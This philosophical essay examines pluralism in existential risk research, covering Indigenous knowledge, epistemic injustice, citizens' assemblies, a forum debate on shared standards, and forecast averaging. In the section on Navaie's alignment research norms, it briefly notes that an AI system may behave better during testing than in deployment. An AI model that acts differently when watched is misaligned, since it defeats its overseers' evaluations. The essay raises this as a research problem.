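Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) says that Indigenous peoples have already been through the hardships that many non-Indigenous people dread most from climate change: ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crash, relocation and cultural disintegration. Colonialism brought all of these. Whyte is Potawatomi, and one of his examples is the removal of Potawatomi communities from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma in the nineteenth century. They had to learn to live in a different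 climate and lost access to many of the plants and animals they had known, which for them was comparable to those species going extinct.

Some of this knowledge is evidence about risk. The Menominee once moved with the seasons across some 10 million acres of the Great Lakes region, until the United States confined them to a reservation about a fiftieth of that size. Whyte describes how they started a timber business in the 1850s that the smaller area could sustain. The forest survives and is still diverse, although the United States ended its government-to-government relationship with the tribe for part of the twentieth century. Whyte also describes how Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, passed political authority between clans, lodges, bands and villages as the seasons changed. A researcher studying which institutions keep working when land, food and government all fail could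 learn from both cases.

Whyte mainly describes a way of deciding what to do, rather than supplying such evidence. He starts from the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan*, which means both ancestor and descendant, and asks how past and future relatives would see the present. He thinks the ancestors would be struck less by the missing plants and animals than by the disempowerment of women and the lack of consent and trust between peoples. He thinks descendants would care more about having trusting relationships and spiritual lives than about the exact preservation of any tradition. This reasoning is a way of working out what to keep rather than a rival forecast, and Whyte says outright that it doesn't need "some ideal of causal accuracy".

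A related worry comes from inside the field. Hobson, who works at the Cambridge centre, and Corry ask in *Existential security* (2023) who gets to define the "humanity" that existential risk researchers want to secure. They point out that people have often defined the human in ways that exclude others, and they fear that powerful states could pass off their own interests as those of the species. Their claim about who should decide could be right whatever the probability of extinction.

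Mitchell and Chaudhury's charge about white futures is harder to assess because it concerns motives. One of their examples is a chapter by the economist Robin Hanson, in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, about refuges for restarting civilisation. A hundred survivors couldn't run an industrial society, so Hanson suggested stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully". Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he had meant to hire them, at whatever pay it took to get their consent, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

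Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange. "Disciplined" most naturally means self-disciplined, and the passage doesn't mention force, so it doesn't support a charge of slavery. Mitchell and Chaudhury could answer his question, though, since by whiteness they seem to mean a social order rather than skin colour, one in which industrial society is the goal of all development. The passage also doesn't mention consent, which Hanson added only in his reply, or the possibility that foragers might have their own ideas about what to rebuild.

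### When ignoring someone is an injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave this kind of complaint its usual name, epistemic injustice. *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways of wronging people in their capacity as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about who is speaking. Fricker's example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which won't believe a Black defendant. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to make an important experience understood because people like them had little part in shaping the common vocabulary, which therefore has no concept for it. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, women had great difficulty explaining to an employer, or even to themselves, what was wrong with what had happened to them.

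A method has no prejudices, but researchers applying one can still do what the jury did if they hold some speakers to stricter rules of evidence than others. A rule that excluded everyone's informal judgement would treat a Menominee forester and an Oxford philosopher alike, but the field has no such rule. People constantly quote Rees's 50% and Ord's one in six, which both rest heavily on personal judgement. A researcher who accepts those figures as informed opinion but dismisses an elder's account of collapse as anecdote needs a reason unrelated to who is speaking. There may well be one, for instance that Ord was addressing existential catastrophe and the elder was not.

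Hermeneutical injustice would lie in the field's definitions. Bostrom has a term for the destruction of a people, but the field's vocabulary makes it hard to say that this destruction was the end of a world. He dates human-made existential risk from 1945, and a Potawatomi listener who thinks her people have already survived an apocalypse will find that, in his terms, what happened to them was not existential.

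Fricker also used the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. An informant tells you things and can disagree with you, whereas you read a source of information much as you read a thermometer. Hanson's refuge is a good test of this distinction because he valued foragers' knowledge more than almost anyone else in the field did. Yet in his original passage he treats them as supplies, listing them along with "the tools they find useful". Hiring them would deal with the charge of coercion, but to treat them as informants, he would also have to ask them whether the refuge was a good idea.

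Neglect alone doesn't prove injustice of either kind. Schuster and Woods found no evidence that Bostrom, or any other scholar in the field, had learned about Indigenous responses to genocide. Prejudice could explain that, but so could a habit of reading people with the same training. Fricker wouldn't count an innocent mistake as testimonial injustice. The field loses the same information either way, and scholars can correct the habit without admitting to prejudice. Mitchell and Chaudhury's article, for example, led the existential security scholar Nathan Sears to look critically at his own bibliographies, according to a tribute to him.

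### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp want a much larger group to have a say. They follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining democracy as rule by a large, cognitively diverse group whose members have equal power and deliberate before they vote. They would put proposals for reducing existential risk before deliberative assemblies and wait for ordinary citizens to approve them. The public would thus decide which risks are worth taking and who may accept them on other people's behalf, which probabilities alone can't settle. For example, a transhumanist may see slowing down technology as dangerous while someone else sees it as cautious, even if they agree on every probability.

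Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for including more people. The first is that humanity's future is a communal project, so anyone who wants to leave people out of it needs a compelling argument. The second, based on formal work by Lu Hong, Scott Page and Landemore, is that people reach better judgements through democratic procedures. The third is that democracies act as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that might kill them.

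Cremer and Kemp's evidence for the fail-safe is mixed. Democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and they make war less likely. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where executives had more emergency powers, after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. These findings are about how whole states govern themselves, which is very different from a few dozen people meeting in a conference room. Cremer and Kemp also mention the common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. They take this as a sign that the public isn't complacent, which is fair. But a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, so a fail-safe against one hazard can make another worse.

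Past assemblies give some idea of what to expect. Cremer and Kemp report that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended wide-ranging policy changes and laws against ecocide. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers an assembly on AI. The centre, part of the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to bring together 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and the assembly produced 20 proposals. The centre also surveyed 734 residents of the region. In its summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, it describes a paradox in which people use AI heavily but worry seriously about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

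Those worries are about harms that people can already see, but the organisers had asked about attitudes to AI in general, so the answers don't show that the Swiss are relaxed about extinction. Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" was specifically about risk. According to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), its members deliberated for five weeks, and the first policy on their agreed list was to stop data centres from taking water and energy that people and ecosystems need. Many existential risk researchers would have begun with loss of control. The recommendations don't show whether the difference arose because the public has noticed something the experts overlook or because the experts know something the public doesn't.

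Cremer and Kemp cite surveys by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which lay people's intuitions about extinction sometimes matched the experts' arguments, depending heavily on how the survey framed the issue. A citizens' assembly has the same weakness, because its organisers write the briefing and invite the speakers. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is attracted to assemblies but thinks that a general commitment to deliberation doesn't show which questions about AI they are suited to. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give an assembly the very large task of slowing the development of dangerously powerful AI. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and the leading AI companies.

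### How much of this bears on extinction

An obvious objection to learning from survivors is that extinction leaves none. The Potawatomi were forced to move to Kansas, but the rest of the world carried on around them. After a nuclear winter, people might have nowhere to go.

The reply is that most routes to extinction pass through a collapse that some people survive at first. If, to use invented numbers, a global collapse has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century and humanity would then have a 1 in 10 chance of dying out, the risk of extinction by this route is 1 in 1,000. Better knowledge of how communities hold together could change the 1 in 10 as much as a better climate model could change the 1 in 100. The Menominee case is relevant to the chance of dying out after a collapse. It isn't evidence about how likely a nuclear war is, and Whyte never suggests that it is.

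Survivors are also a biased sample. Schuster and Woods quote the Anishinaabe activist Winona LaDuke, who says that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere. Researchers can't interview those nations, and if they learned about collapse only from peoples who survived it, they would overestimate how often peoples survive. Archaeology and colonial records can correct for some of this bias, which is one more reason to read the genocide literature.

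Defenders of the toolkit also object that representation and accuracy are different goods. A panel that mirrors the population can still be wrong about whether a virus spreads through the air. Cremer and Kemp concede this about moral views, but they also claim that democracy will improve researchers' predictions. The case for giving people a say does not depend on that claim, because even if assemblies forecast poorly, people would still have a right to refuse a danger that others wanted to impose on them.

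In The Good Robot interview, Schuster gave the example of a lecture in which a well-known existential risk scholar suggested studying how to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. Schuster said that most of these volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that he heard nothing about asking them. Volcanologists and climate modellers can study how much an eruption would cool the atmosphere, but the islanders may know other things that belong in the risk assessment, such as which harbours work in bad weather and who would refuse to leave. The proposal also raises a question of values, about what the mountain means to them, and one of authority, about whether they can say no, which a more accurate estimate of the cooling wouldn't answer.

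Longtermists can fairly reply that the people with most at stake in extinction haven't been born and can't attend an assembly. Cremer and Kemp's fail-safe relies on voters protecting themselves, so it does little for future generations when the living would gain from a risk that falls later. Whyte's practice of consulting descendants is at least an attempt to address this problem. It requires the living to imagine what their descendants would say, but so does every estimate of the value of the far future.

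The hardest objection to meet is that some of these critics don't want better estimates. Mitchell and Chaudhury offer other futures to hope for, but no other way of calculating risk. Chipato and Chandler doubt even those futures, because they suspect that hopeful Indigenous and Black visions of what comes next can return to modern habits of governing and assimilating people. According to *Apocalypse from Below*, many political theorists think the end of the world should play no role in politics, though others have begun to defend apocalyptic thinking.

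A field that exists to reduce the risk of extinction can't adopt that position and continue, but it can use the criticism. Some green thinkers believe that apocalyptic talk tends to produce authoritarian policies. This is a factual claim about response risk, and researchers can investigate it whether or not the people who made it approve of risk research. Refusing to estimate risks also has a drawback. A government with one budget for vaccines and asteroid detection will divide it somehow, and if nobody states how likely either disaster is, officials will rely on guesses that outsiders can't challenge.

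## The case for shared standards, and how far pluralists accept it

The case for shared standards starts from choices that require comparison, such as how a government should split one budget between vaccines and asteroid detection. Defenders argue that common standards let people set priorities, make criticism possible, allow claims to be scored and keep out speculation. Some of these arguments support common methods, such as probabilities and expected value. Others support only common rules for checking one another's work, which most pluralists already accept.

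### What common standards are for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials can spend $50 million on either vaccine factories or a telescope. The factories would cut the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people from 1% to 0.9%, saving 100,000 lives a year on average. The telescope would halve a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike that kills a billion people, saving 500 lives a year on average. To see this gap, officials need both projects expressed in the same unit, which a history of quarantine and a paper on orbits would not provide, however good each was.

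Researchers face the same problem when they choose what to study. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, build on Peirce to compare projects by how much researchers can expect to learn and what resources the work would take. If two projects are equal in one of these respects, they say researchers should choose the one that does better in the other. Usually projects differ in both, so researchers have to weigh expected learning against resources. Duerr and Fischer think they can do this by careful judgement, typically without a numerical calculation.

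A committee can rank ten proposals without putting a number on any of them, so a common unit is less necessary than the telescope example suggests. But a ranking doesn't show how much more the first proposal deserves than the second, which a treasury needs to know when it divides a budget. The unit also has to cover the losses that matter, and a count of lives leaves out the loss of a people or a language.

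The argument from criticism is older. Mill, Peirce and Popper all treated critical exchange as central to knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). Mill expected criticism to improve people's beliefs, while Popper expected it to eliminate false ones. A Popperian critic derives a prediction from a theory and shows that it fails. This only works if the theory's supporters agree that the theory implies the prediction and that the observation is sound. If one researcher argues from a climate model and another from the collapse of an ancient city, each can dismiss the other's objection as the wrong kind of evidence.

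Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of what scientists gain by agreeing. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described long periods of "normal science", in which everyone in a field works within one paradigm. A paradigm is, roughly, a past achievement that shows researchers which problems to tackle and what a good solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, each author has to start from first principles and defend them, so little knowledge accumulates. Once it has one, researchers can take the basics for granted and work in great detail. On Kuhn's account, agreement even helps scientists eventually overthrow a paradigm, because they recognize a failure as an anomaly only if they expected success.

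Existential risk research seems to lack a paradigm, and a defender of shared standards could say that this is why it should settle on one. But Kuhn thought that scientists first adopt a new paradigm largely on faith in its promise, then test that faith on one problem after another during normal science. Researchers who adopted hazard-by-hazard models and expected value for the sake of agreement would get few such tests when studying extinction, so their work would be as narrow as normal science but would lack its main safeguard.

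Kuhn later described a looser kind of agreement, in which scientists with different paradigms still share five values: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. They may weigh these values differently, but this much agreement seems to be enough to support many criticisms. A historian can point out that a model of nuclear war is inconsistent without having a better one, and the modeller can't dismiss this as merely a historian's concern, because modellers value consistency too.

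Shared standards also matter when nobody is able to criticise the work. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that no member of a large physics collaboration fully understands the evidence for its results, so the members have to trust one another. An estimate of deaths from nuclear winter requires the same trust between a fire scientist, a climate modeller and an agronomist. Torsten Wilholt argues that they need to trust more than each other's honesty. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, most research involves choices that trade false positives against false negatives, and anyone who uses a result relies on its author having made those choices with similar priorities. If the fire scientist deliberately overestimates soot, to be safe, and the agronomist underestimates famine, for fear of sounding alarmist, their combined figure represents neither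 person's view of the risk. A common convention would prevent this, but so would a note from each of them saying whether they had aimed high or low.

The most direct argument for using numbers is that numerical forecasts can be scored. Suppose one analyst sees "a real possibility" of a nuclear attack next year and another puts the chance at 2%. The first can claim to have been right whatever happens, but the second can be scored against the outcome. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 2% forecast scores 0.0004 if there is no attack and about 0.96 if there is, while a 20% forecast scores 0.04 or 0.64. Over hundreds of questions, the scores show who forecasts well, whatever their reputation or politics, which can help an outsider much more than an invitation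 to share her perspective.

Whether good scores on ordinary events carry over to extinction is a separate question. A claim can also be checkable without numbers, provided its author says beforehand what would count against it. One famine in a democracy would refute the claim that "no democracy will ever suffer a famine", whereas a single forecast of 2% is compatible with either outcome. Probabilities work very well when similar questions recur, but for a claim about how a particular institution fails, a list of events that should not happen if the claim is true may work better.

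The remaining argument is that nobody has observed a human extinction, so there is little data to test a persuasive account of one against, and the writer's politics can easily fill the gaps. Cremer and Kemp made a similar point about speculation on AI, but a defender can fairly apply it to vulnerability, inequality or any other subject that critics prefer. In the forum thread under the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, Gideon Futerman, its main author, doubted that it makes sense to call anyone an expert on existential risk, because the events haven't occurred. If he is right, deferring to experts won't filter out bad speculation, and the field needs rules that apply to everyone.

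People in the field disagree about which filter to trust. In the same thread, climate risk researcher John Halstead said he would generally trust a report by Open Philanthropy with paid expert reviewers, or a blog post by one of a few authors he named, over the median peer-reviewed study. He thought reviewers don't usually check the mathematics and that seniority and political bias influence what journals publish. Still, he rated the median peer-reviewed study above the typical forum post and wanted more peer-reviewed work on AI. Futerman thought peer review guards against the "Matthew effect", in which people with established reputations get most of the credit, and which he believed was fairly common in existential risk research. Halstead may well be right about journals, but an unknown researcher can't get onto a list of trusted names simply by doing better work.

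### The demand for a criterion

Several readers of the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* wanted to know what its signatories would exclude. A commenter, Quinn, asked for whitelists and blacklists to show which neglected approaches deserve another look and which should stay neglected. Halstead wrote, more provocatively, that if differences are a strength, the field should want many more homophobes, Trump supporters and people who would like China to invade Taiwan. He was sure the signatories didn't want this, so he thought they needed a criterion for telling good diversity from bad, and he suspected theirs was political. In his experience, calls for diversity on the forum had always been calls to fold effective altruism into other left-wing movements.

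Futerman rejected the accusation of bad faith and pointed to the range of people who had signed. He conceded a good deal about the criterion itself. He didn't want racists, homophobes or ableists in the field either, and he agreed that "the tent has to stop somewhere". He raised further difficulties himself, asking why the field shouldn't include people who think God will bring about the apocalypse, and what researchers should do when two methods disagree. He answered that the community would have to negotiate its boundaries as it grew, and that a more pluralist community would be better at this than the signatories were. He said the text was vague because it had to be acceptable to so many different people.

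Halstead was right that this leaves the hard part undone. Both men would exclude racists, but a rule against racism doesn't help anyone choose between a forecasting tournament and a map of how one disaster leads to another. Futerman's question about methods that disagree is more useful, but he didn't answer it. But Halstead asked for too much when he said the declaration had no substance without a criterion. Another commenter pointed out that it can be reasonably obvious that a group needs more of something even when nobody knows how much more. A research centre with twelve economists and no anthropologist could sensibly hire an anthropologist before it has a theory of the ideal mix.

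Halstead also saw a conflict between respect for expertise and the radical democracy he took Futerman to support. He argued that if most voters were climate sceptics who wanted to repeal all climate policy, a radical democrat would have to go along with them, against the peer-reviewed science. Futerman admitted that there was a tension he hadn't resolved, but added that the signatories had asked for a discussion of what peer review is good for and hadn't said that it should always settle a question.

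### Diversity within a group or between groups

Halstead's most interesting argument was about effective altruism as a whole. He estimated that it makes up less than 1% of the social movements that try to do good, and thought that nearly all the rest choose their causes because they sound good, usually from a left-wing standpoint. If effective altruists adopted the majority's outlook in the name of diversity, the world would lose an outlook. His percentages are guesses and his description of everyone else is unkind, but his reasoning doesn't depend on either, because a uniform group can add to the variety of a larger population by remaining different from it.

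If sixteen researchers worked in four centres and used four methods, with four people to each method, each centre could either specialise in one method or have one researcher of each kind. Colleagues in a specialised centre can check each other's work line by line and take their method much further than one person could, but none of them doubts its assumptions. In a mixed centre somebody always doubts the assumptions, but no colleague knows enough to check the details. Kuhn's reasons for agreement are mostly reasons for specialised centres, and they don't require all four centres to specialise in the same method.

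A mixed centre also has trouble protecting its minorities, as the commenter on the Cambridge centre's activists and quieter dissenters had warned. According to this commenter, full meetings of the centre regularly rejected the activists' outlook, but that outlook evidently still represented the centre to outsiders. The commenter thought any pluralist field would have the same difficulty, since some of the groups it tolerates will be much better than others at asserting themselves.

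Besides wider funding, Futerman wanted spaces where people without money or a loud voice would be heard, and he admitted that this would be hard for someone as loud as him. He also defended mixing, arguing that it stops people from caricaturing one another. He had met outsiders who assumed that all effective altruists' work on existential risk repeated Bostrom, and he said he had gained a great deal from arguing with Halstead about climate change. But he and Halstead did not share an office, so separate groups can also benefit as long as their members talk to each other.

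Whether Halstead's argument protects the shared toolkit depends on whether we consider all movements that try to do good or only existential risk studies. Effective altruism is a tiny part of the former, but Beard and Torres guess that longtermist effective altruists may be a significant majority in the latter. A group that makes up most of a field can't do much for the field's variety by staying as it is. Futerman repeatedly said that the signatories were writing about the field, not the movement, but Halstead's replies were mostly about the movement. Halstead could fairly answer that the remedy is to found other groups and leave this one alone. Those groups would need funding, and because the field has so few large donors, that probably means persuading a donor to fund work they think is mistaken.

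### Standards that pluralists accept

The philosopher Helen Longino is one of the best-known advocates of diversity in science, and she insists on shared standards. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that observations support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. People who share an assumption tend not to notice it. One of her examples is the chipped stones that early humans left behind. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution took the stones for hunting tools, while others, who gave more weight to women's gathering, took them for tools to dig up and prepare plants. A community with varied assumptions is more likely to bring such disagreements into the open, but variety alone won't do it. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists the four norms that Longino thinks a community must also meet:

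- It has established venues for criticism.
- Critics appeal to shared, public standards.
- The community is sensitive to criticism.
- Intellectual authority is distributed equally among qualified people.

The second norm is almost the same as the defenders' argument that criticism needs common rules. The others are less comfortable for the field's established researchers. If Cremer's account of her reviewers is accurate and typical, people avoid criticising central figures for fear of losing money, and the field fails the third and fourth norms however rigorous its statistics are. The fourth norm also covers only people who are "qualified". Longino's list doesn't settle whether a Menominee forester is qualified to comment on a model of social collapse, and much of the argument about outside knowledge is over questions like that.

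The list is also somewhat circular. Public standards are supposed to gain authority by surviving criticism, but critics have to appeal to those standards to criticise. In practice, people avoid this problem by questioning one standard at a time. A field might use its rule that authors must state their assumptions to examine its habit of demanding probabilities, but it couldn't easily examine both at once.

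Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, goes further than Longino. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015) summarises him as arguing that science progresses better when one discipline maintains several incommensurable "systems of practice", meaning, roughly, systems that no common measure can rank. His evidence comes from the late eighteenth century, when chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, in favour of oxygen. Incommensurable systems can still share some standards. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier heated the same red powder, a compound of mercury, and collected the same gas. Although Priestley called it dephlogisticated air and Lavoisier called it oxygen, each could repeat the other's experiment and argue about the result.

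Chang wants scientists to do more than tolerate alternatives. In passages that Duerr and Fischer quote, he dismisses idle talk of letting a hundred flowers bloom and calls for actively cultivating "the other 99 flowers". When asked how to exclude bad approaches, he answers that pluralism is about "how many places we should have at the table", and that which approaches get those places is a separate question. This would presumably not satisfy Halstead, who had asked how to decide which approaches to include.

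Duerr and Fischer try to supply it by drawing on the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing it means working on it, which a person can reasonably do while believing it is false. For example, Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worth studying even though it is known to distort real cities. Someone choosing what to pursue may use analogies and rules of thumb that would be poor grounds for acceptance. Often there is no evidence yet, because the purpose of the work is to find some.

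Under Duerr and Fischer's test for whether an idea is worth pursuing, a competent evaluator judges how far it promises virtues such as fit with the evidence, explanatory power and coherence, and with what drawbacks. She sets the weights of these virtues by comparing them with past theories she considers outstanding and with her general views about science, adjusting all three until they fit together. Her conclusions can go against prevailing opinion, and here they mention the physicist John Bell's plea for alternatives to standard quantum mechanics. A field could then admit every idea above some threshold, or rank the ideas and start from the top.

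The choice between a threshold and a ranking affects which proposals get funded. Suppose forty proposals meet the threshold, thirty of them are threat models, and there is money for ten. A panel that ranks proposals and slightly prefers threat models could fill all ten places with them. Futerman suggested at one point that every proposal above a certain threshold could enter a lottery, which would on average give two or three of the ten places to other kinds of proposal. He was replying to a commenter who worried that the more qualities a funder selects for, the less it gets of each. A lottery does have that kind of drawback, since some winners will be weaker than some losers. Futerman accepted that his proposals would trade depth on established lines of research for new ideas.

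A harder problem is that the test needs agreed examples of good work. Duerr and Fischer expect evaluators to end up with similar weights because most of them will admire the same achievements, such as general relativity and the modern theory of evolution. Existential risk researchers have no such list. Someone who thinks Bostrom's 2013 paper is a model of good work will set the weights differently from someone who prefers the 2018 paper on vulnerability, and both could pass the test of coherence. This doesn't refute Duerr and Fischer, who allow for rational disagreement, but it does mean that the approaches their test admits will vary with the evaluator.

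The distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it is still useful here, since it would be reasonable to set a low bar for a small grant to explore one and a much higher bar for advice that a government will act on. Halstead's worry about left-wing activism and Futerman's wish for neglected methods would conflict less if each had said which decision he meant.

People may need even less agreement to act together. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, an idea borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The parties to such an agreement support the same measure for different reasons. Stix and Maas were writing about researchers who worry mainly about AI's present harms and others who worry about its long-term dangers. Both groups might support a law requiring companies to report accidents, one to protect workers and the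 other to catch early signs that people are losing control of AI systems. Maas later signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, whose argument for coalitions relies on the same idea.

Such agreements only partly avoid the need for common standards. If companies report no accidents under the reporting law, the two sides have to decide whether none happened or whether companies hid them, which requires agreeing on what would count as evidence. Their different reasons will also matter again when they have to choose between two laws.

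Cremer and Kemp also ask the field to converge on a methodology that is trustworthy and that others can replicate. The 2021 version of their paper had the subtitle *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk*. On this point they are closer to the toolkit's defenders than to Chang, who would keep several systems going indefinitely.

### A code for one branch of the field

A recent proposal for AI alignment research shows how easily rules for criticism get mixed with rules for method. Alignment researchers try to keep the behaviour of very capable AI systems compatible with human values. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that their claim is unusually hard to support, because they must show that something will not happen. A system that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may do something disastrous in the rest, and it may also behave better during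 testing. Navaie therefore proposes a code of eight principles, each scored 0, 1 or 2.

Navaie doesn't divide the principles into rules for criticism and rules for method, but most of them fall fairly clearly on one side:

| Principle | What researchers must do | What it mainly constrains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Register plans in advance; release code and data, or explain what they withhold | Criticism |
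| 2. Full reporting | Report failures, funding and conflicts of interest; correct errors publicly | Criticism |
| 3. Evidence-proportional claims | Match each claim to quantified support or a formal proof | Method |
| 4. Independent verification | Let outsiders replicate or attack the main claim | Criticism |
| 5. Artefact stewardship | Keep data, models and software available and usable | Criticism |
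| 6. Red-teaming | Have critics try to break the result, starting from an explicit threat model | Both |
| 7. Uncertainty accounting | List assumptions and unknowns, and quantify uncertainty | Both |
| 8. Epistemic hygiene, or decision relevance | Label conjecture; explain what a claim does and doesn't imply | Criticism |

Navaie calls the eighth principle "epistemic hygiene" in the list of duties and "decision relevance" in the scoring rules, where the duties also differ. Either version would help critics.

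A historian who studies who refused orders in organisations that planned mass killing might want to apply her findings to a laboratory that could release a dangerous AI system. She could meet much of the code without changing how she works, by announcing beforehand which archives she will search, publishing her documents, reporting the cases that don't fit and inviting a rival to go through the same files. But under the scoring rules for the third principle, largely qualitative claims without clear metrics or baselines get zero, so she would fail that principle however good her evidence was.

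The seventh principle is harder to judge. It asks for a list of assumptions, gaps and possible failures, which would help any critic and can be written in ordinary words. But Navaie also wants researchers to quantify their uncertainty with Bayesian or similar methods. Where data are scarce, he recommends testing experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do best. These techniques are sensible but belong to the statistical part of the shared toolkit. The sixth principle similarly brings in the threat model, so someone who starts from a society's weaknesses rather than from an attacker would have to rearrange the work to earn full marks.

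Navaie's code has lighter rules for early work. Exploratory researchers need only label their conjectures, keep a simple record of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Stricter rules, including an analysis plan and a replication package, apply once researchers use empirical claims "to steer research agendas". Duerr and Fischer would disagree with that threshold, because deciding what to study next is their main example of a decision that calls for looser standards. The difference matters to newcomers, because someone who thinks that everyone has overlooked a danger wants above all to steer the agenda, and usually has less evidence than the people already working on something else. Navaie worries that the code might deter exploratory research, and that its costs could favour well-equipped laboratories unless funders pay for independent checks.

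Navaie's limited evidence suggests that alignment researchers most need to improve on rules for criticism. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations and none cited an independent check of its central claim. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, every group of papers averaged 1 for evidence-proportional claims and 0 for both full reporting and uncertainty accounting. Navaie coded the pilot alone and chose the eight papers by hand, so these figures are only indicative. In the audit's summary, Navaie also describes independent verification as near zero in all four groups, but three of them score 0.75 or 1 in the audit's table.

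Navaie hopes that open records will let outsiders challenge a close-knit community, and cites a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that people in AI safety rely heavily on trust and reputation. For that purpose, the third principle could require only that authors match the strength of a claim to the evidence for it, whatever kind of evidence they have. The historian could then meet it, but her reviewers would have to know how historians judge whether a document is reliable, and a journal of alignment research would probably have to look outside the field for such reviewers.

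## When different methods reduce error

Agreeing on rules for weighing a historian's evidence alongside a modeller's does not guarantee that using both will give better answers. But Cremer and Kemp think researchers are more likely to predict accurately how extinction might happen if the field invites people who think differently. This claim about accuracy is separate from their case for representation, and part of it rests on arithmetic.

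### What averaging does to mistakes

The simplest case is a group whose members each estimate a number and then take the average. For any set of estimates:

(average estimate − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − average estimate)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's answer. The first term on the right is the average squared error of its members, and the last term is the spread of their estimates. The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page promoted this as the "Diversity Prediction Theorem", but it is only algebra and holds for any estimates, however inaccurate.

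Suppose the true value is 10 and two analysts answer 14 and 16. Their squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. Their average answer is 15 and each analyst is 1 away from it, so the spread is 1 and the group's squared error is 25. If the second analyst answers 4 instead, that analyst is still off by 6, so the average squared error is still 26. But the average answer is now 9, so the spread is 25 and the group's squared error is 1. The group does better because the analysts' mistakes are now in opposite directions, although neither analyst is more accurate.

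If a third analyst with a bad method adds an answer of 40 to the 14 and the 4, the average rises to 19.3 and its squared error to about 87. The spread rises from 25 to 230, but the average individual squared error rises even more, from 26 to 317. A new member changes both terms of the identity, which people forget when they cite it as proof that more diversity means more accuracy. If everyone is accurate, the group is accurate even with no spread, but a large spread alone does not guarantee accuracy. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, devotes an appendix to the unequal roles of ability and diversity, and accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in arguing for diversity.

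Still, an inaccurate newcomer can sometimes help. If a third analyst joins the two who answered 14 and 16, and she answers 0, her estimate is the worst of the three, but the average becomes exactly 10, the true value. If she had answered 40, the squared error of the average would have risen from 25 to about 178. A like-minded group can therefore gain from someone less accurate than any of its members, as long as her errors go in the opposite direction. But a group that knew the direction of its own errors could correct them without adding anyone.

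Taking the median limits the error that one extreme estimate can add. The median of 4, 14 and 40 is 14, which has a squared error of 16. That is much lower than the 87 from averaging all three estimates, but higher than the 1 from averaging only 4 and 14.

Averaging is particularly awkward for existential risk because estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude. If three researchers put a risk at one in a million, one in ten thousand and one in ten, the ordinary average is about one in 30, almost entirely because of the last estimate. Averaging the exponents instead gives about one in 4,600. The identity holds on either scale, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

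### Twenty analysts who count as two

Mistakes cancel only if people don't all make the same ones. Suppose that *n* analysts make errors of the same typical size, that their errors average out to zero over many questions, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. At *r* = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at *r* = 1 they are identical. If one analyst's error has variance σ², the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* analysts with unrelated errors it would be σ²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

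*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty analysts with *r* = 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent ones. With *r* = 0.1 they count as about 6.9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.5, going from twenty analysts to forty would raise it only from 1.90 to 1.95, and even a thousand analysts would count as fewer than two.

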